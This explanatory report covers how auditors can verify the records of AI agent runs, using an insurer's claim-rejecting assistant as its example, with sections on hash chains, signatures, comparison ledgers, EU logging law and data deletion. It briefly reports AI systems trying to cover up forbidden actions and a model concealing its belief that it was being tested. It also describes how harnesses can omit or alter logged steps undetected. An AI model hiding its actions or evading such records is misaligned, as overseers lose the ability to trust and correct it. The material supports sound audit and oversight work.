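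Live tests have advantages too, because old collections seem to become easier as newer models learn their contents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that agents often guess an answer from what they learned in training and search only to confirm it. On its questions about recent and obscure facts, models without search answered fewer than 2% correctly. Agents with search scored much lower than on older tests, and their ranking changed. These results don't measure the effect of live search alone, because the questions were different as well.

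Live tests can also give stable comparisons. Huang and colleagues ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and judged the work promptly each time. The scores showed no systematic decline, and the differences between runs were small compared with the gaps between agents. *TimeWarp* (2026) is more critical of live tests, partly because CAPTCHAs interfere with automated agents and will probably become more restrictive. Stable averages are little help to an auditor, who needs to examine one particular decision.

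### Memory that changes between runs

The policy index changes when the insurer's staff update it, but the assistant may change its own memory in any run. Suppose the note about damp was in memory when the assistant rejected the claim, and two months later another run merged the note with the storm claim into a summary, "customer has recurring leaks". An auditor who opens the memory after eight months would find only the summary and might think the model had read it before the decision.

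To prevent this, the insurer can log every addition, edit and deletion with its time and the run that made it. Software can then rebuild the memory as it was at any moment. The passages alone can't replace this log, because in Hagar's experiment a memory changed which results the agents cited even when the search results were the same.

Researchers have paid less attention to auditing memory than to making it useful. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks and sorts them by the stages of memory they deal with. A work could count under several stages.

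| Stage | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 | 62% |
| Writing them | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used them | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting them | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back to an earlier state | 27 | 6% |

The researchers call these figures scoping estimates, not a census. The real imbalance may well be larger, because they searched especially hard for work on topics such as deletion and rollback. But it is shrinking, as the share of works that covered auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. None of the 27 works on rollback reported how often an agent recovered from a corrupted memory or what resources the recovery took.

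Ding and colleagues also warn that a summary can lose the exact date or reference number that a later decision needs, and that a deleted memory can survive in material derived from it. If the insurer deleted the note about damp, the summary about recurring leaks could still count against the customer in the next claim.

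## How can an auditor tell that a record is genuine and that nothing is missing?

Suppose the insurer kept everything an auditor could want: the prompts, the policy clauses, the weather page and a log of every change to its assistant's memory. The auditor still has only the insurer's word that nobody edited those files in the last eight months, and that the assistant did nothing else. Cryptography can largely establish a record's integrity, meaning that it hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but can't show whether anything is missing. For that, the auditor needs another record to compare with the insurer's.

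### Hashes, chains, signatures and timestamps

The digests that NovaFabric saves for some tool results are hashes, short strings of characters that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. If the auditor had received the weather page's hash on the day of the decision, a matching hash eight months later would show that the page had not changed. A hash that the insurer kept beside the page would be much weaker evidence, since anyone who could edit the page could also replace its hash.

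A hash chain extends this to a log. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the rule as *h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁), which means that each entry's hash covers its own text joined to the hash of the entry before. Here is a chain for part of the insurer's run, with invented hashes of only four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
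| 1 | Searched the policy, got two clauses | 0000 | a31f |
| 2 | Opened a weather page, light rain | a31f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Closed the claim without payment | 7c02 | e95d |

Suppose an employee changes "light rain" to "no rain" in entry 2. The entry's hash is now 1b6e, which doesn't match the stored 7c02. If the employee replaces 7c02 with 1b6e, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the old value. But the employee can recalculate that hash too, which makes the whole chain consistent again. The auditor would notice the change only if somebody outside the insurer had kept a copy of e95d.

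Now suppose nobody edits anything, but the assistant had opened a second weather page before it closed the claim, which reported heavy rain. If the software never logged that visit, the chain would be identical to the one in the table. Every hash would be correct, and an outsider's copy of e95d would still match.

Entries can also disappear from the end. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a short test in which a chained log exposed every altered entry but no deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a chain that mixes a secret key into each hash detected all 500 attempts to alter, delete, reorder or forge entries. But none of the attempts removed the last entry, and in all of them the tamperer didn't know the key, whereas the insurer would know its own key.

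To sign a file digitally, the signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, so the insurer would find it hard to deny signing the log. But the signature doesn't show that the log is true or prevent the insurer from signing a different version later.

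A trusted timestamp makes that harder. The insurer sends the log's hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. This proves that the log existed by that time, without revealing its contents to the service. It doesn't prove when the logged events took place, or that nobody edited the log before sending the hash.

### Why a replayed page has no stable hash

Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, tested whether hashing can verify the replayed page that readers of a web archive see. They replayed 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives 39 times each over about 14 months, each time combining the hashes of a page's parts into a single hash. Where an archive offered the original files, they left out banners and rewritten text, which they expected to change.

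Even so, 88.45% of the pages produced more than one hash, and about 16% produced a different hash every time. Roughly 40% had already changed by the second download.

The causes the researchers describe were innocent. On one page, a script chose one of three header images at random. Another page lacked an image on 17 November 2017 but had it the next day, because the researchers' first visit had prompted the Internet Archive to fetch it from the live web. One archive delivered its pages through Cloudflare, which disguised email addresses in the HTML differently each time to hide them from spammers.

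An outsider who relied on these hashes would get false alarms from most genuine pages and could easily dismiss real tampering as another false alarm. It's better to hash the WARC or WACZ file that the crawler saved, because replay doesn't alter it, but the public can rarely do this. The Internet Archive publishes hashes of its WARC files but doesn't offer the files of its general collection for download.

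For the same reason, the insurer should hash the saved requests and replies, not a transcript on a dashboard or the output of a replay. A replay that reads today's date may produce different text even when the files are intact.

### Signed captures and American courts

A WACZ file contains a list of its parts and their hashes. *WACZ Signing and Verification* (Kreymer, Cushman and Summers) explains how to sign the hash of that list, so that one signature covers the whole file. In the simpler version, the file includes a public key, and the reader has to find out elsewhere who owns the key. In the fuller version, the signer has a certificate for its web domain, like those that identify secure websites, and an outside service timestamps the signature. The file fails the check if its stated creation time is more than ten minutes from the timestamp.

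Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023) gives the example of an Associated Press article that displays a tweet from a signed WACZ file. The signature shows that a server belonging to Starling Lab, a research group, made the copy at a certain time. It can't show that Twitter sent the tweet, so readers have to trust Starling Lab for that. The encryption on a web connection protects data in transit, but the recipient can't use it to prove to anyone else what was sent, because both ends hold the same keys and either could have produced the messages.

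American courts have often relied on similar trust. In *Marten Transport LTD v Plattform Advertising Inc* (2016), a federal court in Kansas accepted screenshots from the Wayback Machine on the testimony of an Internet Archive employee. According to TMCA's *Federal Court Travels "Wayback" and Takes Judicial Notice of Internet Archive*, the court noted that nobody had suggested that the Wayback Machine added anything to a page beyond a toolbar and the code that makes links work. The court also took judicial notice of what the screenshots showed, which means accepting a fact without further proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it.

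The Wayback Machine can fill a page with files captured on other dates, and it has sometimes included content from the live web.

Other courts have disagreed about how much proof to demand. The law firm Siskinds cites a 2018 Second Circuit appeal, *United States v. Gasperini*, in which the archive's office manager explained how it captures pages. Siskinds contrasts this with district courts in the Ninth Circuit, which are more relaxed and often take judicial notice. The Fifth Circuit has been stricter. A company, Davie Shoring, offered a Wayback Machine copy of auction terms that were no longer online, and the trial court took judicial notice of it. National Law Journal's *5th Circuit Raises Bar for Website Snapshots* (2022) reports that the appeal court reversed that decision. Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* suggests that a written certification of the process that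 produced the page could be enough under a newer rule of evidence.

### Signing the record of an AI run

Signing an AI run works in much the same way. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, ranks the protection of an agent's log on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. A level 1 log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that outsiders can check without relying on the original system. An insurer that alone controls the signing key could reach level 3 and still sign a false log.

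The researchers used Aegis, their own software, to measure the delay this protection adds. Aegis intercepts each tool call before the tool runs, extracts the call's text, sends it to a checking service, classifies the call's risk and applies the operator's policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and produces a signed, chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model call usually takes at least a second.

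Most of the 8.3 milliseconds probably comes from the checking. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that a signature takes about 0.1 milliseconds and a hash chain update takes under 0.015. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports that another recorder adds 2.7 milliseconds per run in total, including 0.8 to seal the record. None of these tests shows how such software performs with thousands of simultaneous customers, but speed is unlikely to stop an insurer from signing its logs. False alarms could cause longer delays. Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and a call that waits for a human reviewer takes far longer than a few milliseconds.

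*NovaFabric* can seal a run's folder of files with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a log that can only grow. The log is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single one remains, so a change to any entry changes the final hash. The developer acknowledges several limits. Sealing is off unless the user turns it on. A signature shows only that somebody had the key, unless a trusted party has tied the key to a name. Anyone can set up a timestamp service and issue timestamps showing any time they choose, so NovaFabric labels a timestamp "unanchored" if the auditor hasn't supplied the certificate of a service they trust. No outsider signs or witnesses the log's final hash. A valid seal also doesn't rule out gaps left by a failed recording.

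### An operator that records itself

The employee who testified in Kansas worked for the Internet Archive, which was not a party to the case. A web archive is usually a third party in this sense. A site can send its crawler a misleading page, but once the archive has the page, the site can't choose what goes into the file. The insurer, by contrast, writes the record that the auditor will use to judge it. (There are exceptions on the web as well. Someone in a dispute can use ArchiveWeb.page to capture the other side's website and sign the file personally.)

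An outsider can't simply crawl the insurer's assistant instead, because from outside it would see only the claim and the letter.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the source code of 16 agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. The model found none, and neither did a model from another company. The researchers then added a hash chain to one coding agent's log and made the agent's harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because the harness had hashed the false version.

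Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, its records of 19 out of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls, though they still looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't reliably expose such faults. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked models and people whether each record was genuine. The model that was best at telling the two apart flagged 49% of the altered copies as altered, along with 5% of the genuine records. A panel of human readers flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. Another model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the genuine records.

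### Comparing two records

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures can't establish that a log is complete. Suppose an agent sends two emails in a month, both with a person's approval. In a second version of that month, it also sends a third email without approval and omits it from its log. The log is identical in both versions, so any method that reads only the log must reach the same conclusion about both. If it concludes that every email had approval, it is wrong about the second version. The only sound conclusion is that nobody can tell from the log whether every email had approval. Signatures, chains and outside copies of the hashes don't help, because they are also identical in both versions.

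A breach is easier to prove than compliance. For example, if a system needs approval for every email it sends, one email in the mail server's own log is enough to prove a breach when a complete and independent list of approvals has no entry covering it.

The most direct remedy is a second record that the agent's software can't write to. Dai and colleagues forced all of an agent's network traffic through a proxy that kept its own ledger, and separately logged every process that ran and every file that changed. They compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as an invention or alteration. On 84 runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, they caught 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms. But in an earlier test, with only the exceptions they had named in advance, they flagged 37 of 115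 genuine records, mostly because a run's last tool result never goes back to the model and so never reached the ledger.

The harness can also give the model false data. In some runs, the researchers changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw it, so the ledger of model traffic contained the same false result as the record. The process log had the true result and exposed all 11 cases. If the insurer's harness altered the weather page before passing it to the model, the model traffic would show light rain, and only a copy of the weather site's original reply would reveal the change.

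A more basic problem is that the insurer would probably run the proxy too. Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest, and accept that without this assumption the ledger can only be used to check whether the operator's records agree with each other.

The model provider's copy is better evidence because the insurer can't edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger byte for byte. A provider's list of calls would also show whether the insurer had asked the model fifty times and kept the answer it liked best. But the provider may delete its copies within 30 days, so someone would have to compare the two records every month rather than wait for a complaint. The provider also can't confirm that the payments company closed the claim.

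To check for missing entries, the auditor can compare the insurer's log with the payments company's. Zhao describes a signed log that lists three emails when the mail server recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, its log entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the account. So a mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not always what. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a logging proxy for agents, plans a test based on this comparison. The test would interrupt the proxy on purpose and measure what share of the calls the receiving service received have a matching log entry. The target is 100%, but there are no results yet.

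Sequence numbers can expose some gaps without a second record. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes that independent software monitor each route by which an agent can act, such as model calls, tool calls and memory writes, and number the actions it detects. If the tool calls in a log are numbered 1, 2 and 4, the auditor knows that one is missing. Actions on an unmonitored route never get numbers, so their absence leaves no gap, and an insurer that assigns its own numbers can hide a deletion by renumbering the entries before signing them.

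The insurer could also regularly give its latest hash to an outsider. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) publishes such hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The customer would be a simpler recipient. If the rejection letter had included the run's final hash and number of entries, the insurer could not have rewritten or shortened the log later without contradicting the letter. The hash protects only what the insurer had logged by then, and an insurer that wanted to hide the heavy-rain page would leave it out before computing the hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal.

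An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines makes it much easier for an auditor to repeat a decision, but it loses the provider as an outside witness to what the model received. To replace that witness, the insurer would have to send the model's traffic through another organisation's proxy and let that organisation see its customers' claims.

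## What must operators keep by law, and what may they not keep?

A record detailed enough for an auditor contains the customer's name, address and account of what happened at home, and sometimes details about other people. European law requires some operators to keep logs of their AI systems, but it also forbids nearly all operators from keeping personal data they don't need.

### The AI Act's logging duties

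The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of the products in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people notice risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on the market, and supervise it in daily use. Most operators have to work out for themselves which events those are. Only remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist, has a fixed minimum: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input behind each match, and the people who verified the result. This list leaves out input that produced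 no match, so an auditor who suspects that the system missed someone may have no image to rerun the search with.

Article 12 of the Act requires "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose. It doesn't require runs to be replayable, and it doesn't mention exact prompts or saved tool replies.

Some readers interpret Article 12 more broadly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model, identifying the exact training data, and keeping enough information to reconstruct how the developer produced the model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. Both ideas would help an auditor, but they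 go further than the wording of Article 12.

Two other articles of the Act determine who keeps the logs. A "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, so an insurer that built its assistant on a hosted model would be both the provider and the deployer of the assistant. Under *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

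An operator that deleted everything after six months would have nothing left for an auditor who arrived after eight. If customers can complain for a year, six months is arguably not an "appropriate" period, but the Act doesn't specify a longer one. The duty also covers only logs under the operator's control, so it leaves out whatever the supplier of a hosted model keeps on its own servers.

These duties don't apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but they allow the Commission to relax logging requirements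 for some Annex I products if other product law protects people equally well.

A system already in use before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Operators will have to decide whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

The AI Act's logging articles probably do not apply to the insurer's assistant. Annex III covers insurance only where an AI system assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life or health cover, and the customer's claim is for storm damage to a house. The insurer still has other reasons to keep a record, such as complaints, lawsuits and financial regulation.

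### What the standards and guidance add

Standards bodies are filling in some of the detail missing from Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had just reached its final draft. ISO/IEC's project listing, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still shows it at that stage, and *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists a final draft of the European version. A separate European standard, EN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, it refers to ISO/IEC 24970, and its drafters want the EU to recognise it officially under the AI Act. Companies that follow a recognised standard are presumed to comply with the rules it covers.

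ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the logging standard, tells operators to choose which events to log according to risk. They must justify that choice in the technical documentation, along with any limits on logging for privacy reasons, and explain what the system does if the log runs out of space. Operators must be able to connect related entries only where this is feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk, so an operator could follow the draft and still be unable to replay a run.

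According to the same draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and this can change later. In the insurer's case, perhaps nobody would have thought the note about damp worth saving until the customer complained. This is a good argument for logging widely, but under data protection law a company should generally know why it needs personal data before collecting it.

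The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends more. It advises developers to log each tool call's parameters and outcome, to include in the reasoning traces how the agent divided up its goal and which plans it rejected, and to give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The company that deploys the agent should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts, and whoever coordinates multiple agents should keep their records consistent.

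This guidance is voluntary, and a customer of a hosted model may not be able to follow all of it. If the supplier withholds the model's raw reasoning, the insurer can't log the plans the model rejected. The European rule, Article 12, requires automatic logging but doesn't mention tamper-evidence or reconstruction. Bengio and colleagues also see regulators in several countries converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions, which overstates the European rule.

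They also cite a warning from Google that attackers target logs, because logs can contain users' messages and sensitive details from tool calls. Following the advice more closely therefore increases what a thief could learn from an operator's logs.

### Duties to delete, and promises not to keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and requires organisations to delete or anonymise it once they no longer need it. People can also ask for their data to be erased. The AI Act doesn't override these rules. One of its few special rules lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias in an AI system, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

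The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The insurer could therefore refuse to delete its record of the run behind a disputed rejection. It would have more trouble justifying keeping a neighbour's phone number that the customer had mentioned in passing. The possibility that an auditor might one day want the data is also a weak reason for keeping every word of every conversation.

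Contracts can restrict records further. Under a zero-retention agreement, a model supplier doesn't store the customer's prompts or the model's responses after answering. An insurer that signs one protects its claimants from a leak at the supplier, but then no one outside the insurer has a copy of the prompts and responses.

Trade secrets more often justify restricting access to records than deleting them. The insurer may not want customers to read its rules for detecting fraud, and the supplier may not want anyone to read its model's reasoning. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides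 how much the person may see.

Copyright applies to many of the pages the assistant retrieves. Saving a newspaper's report of the storm means copying it, and the publisher may have reserved its rights or may object to automated copying, as do many publishers that block web archives. A private copy for a legal dispute is probably easier to defend than a collection the insurer publishes or sells, but the rules vary by country. The insurer could keep only a short extract and a hash, but an auditor then couldn't give the model the whole article again.

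### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was deleting conversations that users had erased, normally within 30 days. The publishers suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to erase the conversation.

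On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. This included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary developer accounts, but not Enterprise customers or developers with zero-retention agreements.

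OpenAI objected that the order would break its promises to users, conflict with privacy laws and require a lot of engineering. It also argued that the publishers were only guessing about what the deleted conversations contained. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. Wang refused requests from individual users to oppose the order in court.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI resumed its normal deletions but had to keep what it had already saved.

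The parties then disputed who could read the logs. The publishers wanted a sample of 20 million conversations, but OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so it contained no conversations from the months when the preservation order was in force.

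The case shows that a court order can override a company's promise to delete data, even for users who have nothing to do with the dispute. A legal duty to preserve logs may also help little with replay. The order covered output logs but didn't require OpenAI to keep the model versions or settings needed to run the conversations again.

### Removing the claimant's name

Removing names did little harm to the publishers' sample, because they were looking for copies of their articles. It does much more harm if an auditor wants to run a model again. Suppose the insurer's assistant received the first of these lines, and the insurer later redacted its record to the second:

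`Claim from Marta Kowalczyk: rain came through the roof on Sunday night.`

`Claim from [NAME]: rain came through the roof on Sunday night.`

Redaction changes the tokens the model receives, and probably their number, which would move the later words to new positions. The model's calculations change from that point on, and so does the probability of every word it might write. The harness repeats the claim in each request, so all four model calls change. If the decision is nearly tied, the redaction alone could change it.

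Even deterministic software may decide differently on a redacted claim, because the input has changed. If the model rejects the redacted claim too, the auditor learns that it can reach that decision without the name. If it accepts the claim, the auditor can't tell whether the name influenced the original decision or whether any small change would have had the same effect. The name may also be what the auditor needs to investigate, since the model could infer the customer's sex or national origin from it.

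Redaction also disrupts the faster check, in which the model scores the saved answer without writing a new one. The saved letter begins "Dear Ms Kowalczyk", but a model that has seen only `[NAME]` would give that surname a tiny probability, so a genuine letter could look like a forgery. The insurer could redact the letter too, but the auditor would then be checking text that the model never wrote.

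Redaction causes fewer problems for replay with saved replies, because the model doesn't run. The fingerprint of the original request no longer matches the redacted record, but the recorder can redact each new request in the same way before comparing it with the record. The recorder needs to use a different label for each person, such as `[NAME_1]` and `[NAME_2]`, or two requests might become identical. The replay can still fail if the harness's code uses the name to look up the customer's policy.

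*NovaFabric* lists masking, redaction proofs and erasure receipts among its features. These tools can help an insurer show that it removed something, but they can't restore the words the model received. Redaction may also leave a customer identifiable, for example if it removes the name from a claim but leaves the street address.

### Deletable keys and restricted access

An insurer can also encrypt each customer's records with a separate key. As long as the key exists, an auditor can decrypt the exact original records and rerun the model on them. To erase the records, the insurer destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in old backups. This works only if no copy of the key or of the unencrypted text survives. The hashes of the encrypted files still match, so the insurer can delete one customer's data without breaking the log's hash chain.

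If the insurer uses a single key for each customer, destroying it erases everything encrypted with it, and that customer's run can no longer be replayed. If the name had its own key, the insurer could destroy only that key and keep the rest, but the record would then have the same problems as any redacted record. Policy clauses and weather pages usually contain nothing about the customer, so they don't need to be encrypted with the customer's key.

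A third option is to keep the full record and restrict who can use it. The auditor works in a controlled environment, can run the assistant on the original text, and takes away only approved findings. This option is the best of the three for replay, but the insurer still holds all the personal data, so it doesn't satisfy a valid request for erasure.

It also requires trust in whoever runs the environment. In the New York Times case, lawyers for the publishers searched OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results, though they had no reason to think it was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested.

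| Method | Replay with saved replies | Re-execution | Personal data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Works if new requests get the same redaction and the code doesn't need the missing text | Uses different input, so may give a different answer | Gone only where the insurer found and removed it |
| Encryption, then deletion of the key | Impossible for that customer's run | Impossible from that record | Unreadable if no key or unencrypted copy survives |
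| Restricted access | Works | Works if the model is still available | All still there |

### How long to keep a record

Supporters of longer retention can point out that harm often comes to light slowly. A customer may not know that software made the decision, or may complain only after hearing from others with the same problem. Discrimination may become clear only across several years of claims. If the prompt has been deleted by then, nobody can recreate it, and a dispute comes down to the insurer's word against the customer's. The insurer also chooses the deletion date, so a short retention period can protect it from evidence of its own mistakes. Deleting records to protect customers' privacy may therefore hurt those customers.

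People who want shorter retention can point out that most customers never complain, yet all of them bear the risk of a leak. Stored conversations may also be used for other purposes. A court may order their disclosure in an unrelated case, and the insurer may be tempted to use an old note about damp to set next year's premium. Customers who know that every word stays on file may leave out details that would have helped their claim. Old records also become less useful, because an exact prompt can't be rerun once the model is no longer available. If a complaint arrives before the records are deleted, the insurer can suspend deletion for that claim without having kept everyone else's records.

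A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record of each rejected claim until the deadline for complaints and lawsuits has passed, and to delete most accepted claims much sooner. But an auditor looking for discrimination has to compare accepted and rejected claims, so the insurer should also keep a random sample of accepted claims for the same period, encrypted and with restricted access. The insurer would still be holding data for years on some people who have no complaint, and would have to justify the size of the sample.

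## How complete must a record be for an audit?

Everything an insurer keeps costs money to protect and may expose something private about a customer, so the insurer needs to know when it has kept enough. It could keep whatever might have affected the model's output, because nobody can foresee what an auditor will ask or what tools the auditor will have. Or it could keep only what an auditor needs to check whether its assistant followed the rules. A full record of the rejected claim would include the note about damp and, if possible, the model's weights, while a rule-based record might include little more than the tool calls and approvals.

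### Keeping everything that could affect the output

A full record has no clear boundary. On an ordinary server, other customers' requests in the same batch can change an answer, and no insurer could keep those requests. A practical record would contain every token the model read or wrote, the settings and the weights. An auditor could use these to recompute the model's activations later, apart from small rounding differences, and study them with tools that didn't exist when the model made its decision.

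*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes one such tool, a pair of language models that translate activations into text and back. The verbalizer receives the numbers from one point inside the model under study and writes a description of them. The reconstructor predicts the original numbers from that description alone. The researchers trained the two together and rewarded them for close reconstructions. Leaving out something important would make the reconstruction worse, so the training favours informative descriptions.

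Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The descriptions also revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. These would interest an auditor who suspects that the customer's name influenced the decision.

Suppose the insurer's assistant rejected the claim in April 2026, a month before the tool came out, and the audit began in December. If the insurer used an open-weight model and had kept its weights and the tokens, the auditor could run the tokens through the model and use the tool to describe its activations just before it closed the claim. If the insurer had kept only a list of tool calls, the auditor could not use the tool.

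Some details in the description may be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings about Claude with other methods, and an auditor would have to do the same. If the description mentioned recurring damp, for example, the auditor could delete the note, repeat the decision many times and see whether rejections became rarer. Each model needs its own verbalizer and reconstructor, because both start as copies of that model. The researchers have released trained pairs for some popular open models, but only the provider could train a pair for a closed one.

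Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on explaining completely how models work inside. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted", which is also what the insurer's auditor wants to know. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The case for keeping tokens and weights therefore rests partly on the hope that these tools will improve.

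### Keeping what the rules require

Nian and colleagues would keep less: a record of the actions that matter to an operator's policies, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handoffs between agents, but not of "every latent model state". From this record, an auditor should be able to reach a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and how well the evidence was protected. Each part depends on a different property of the record, which they call a dimension of auditability.

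| Dimension | What the auditor would check in the insurer's log | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Whether it includes the payments call, with its details and result | Share of relevant actions logged, and share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | Whether it includes the attempt that timed out before the successful one | Share of the run's phases logged, and how much of the run is missing |
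| Policy checkability | Whether it contains enough to tell if the call broke a rule | Share of rules that can be decided, and the delay before a breach becomes detectable |
| Responsibility attribution | Whether it links the call to the assistant and to whoever gave the instruction | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility, and the average length recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have edited it unnoticed | Level of protection, from none to signed, and the time needed to verify it |

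An operator sets a minimum for most of these measures, and a run is auditable if it meets every minimum. But a run can score well even if its log has an important gap. Suppose the insurer's run has four relevant actions: the policy search, the weather request, the payments call and the sending of the letter. Each needs four fields: the tool's name, its input, its result and the time. The log has all of these except the input and result of the payments call.

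- Share of actions logged: 4/4 = 100%
- Average share of fields kept: (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 87.5%

An insurer with a minimum of 85% would pass this log, although nobody could tell from it whether the claim had closed. Nian and colleagues don't say how high to set the minimums, which they expect to vary with each deployment's risks and regulations.

They also prove a simple proposition about the fields. Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve every use of the payments tool. To check this rule, an auditor needs the fields *F* = {tool, time, approval}. Let *R* be the set of all fields that the log contains about the relevant steps. The auditor can decide whether the assistant obeyed the rule only if *R* contains every member of *F*. If no entry has an approval field, approval isn't in *R*, so no auditor can decide.

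Logging more events in the same format wouldn't help the insurer, because *R* would still contain only the tool and the time for each one. If a supervisor approved the payments call in one run and nobody approved it in another, the two logs would be identical, so no auditor could tell the runs apart. Zhao's example of the missing email relied on the same comparison, but the log in that example lacked an entry, whereas this one includes every event.

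Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a deep result", but it gives the insurer an easy check to run before launch. For each rule, the insurer can list the fields an auditor would need and see whether the log has them. Nobody can check a full record for completeness this way, because there is no list of everything that might matter.

A rule-based record is weak because it depends on rules that already exist. Suppose a regulator decides next year that insurers may not use notes from earlier conversations against a claimant. If the insurer's log doesn't show which notes the assistant read, nobody can tell whether past rejections met the new standard, and later analysis can't recover the missing information.

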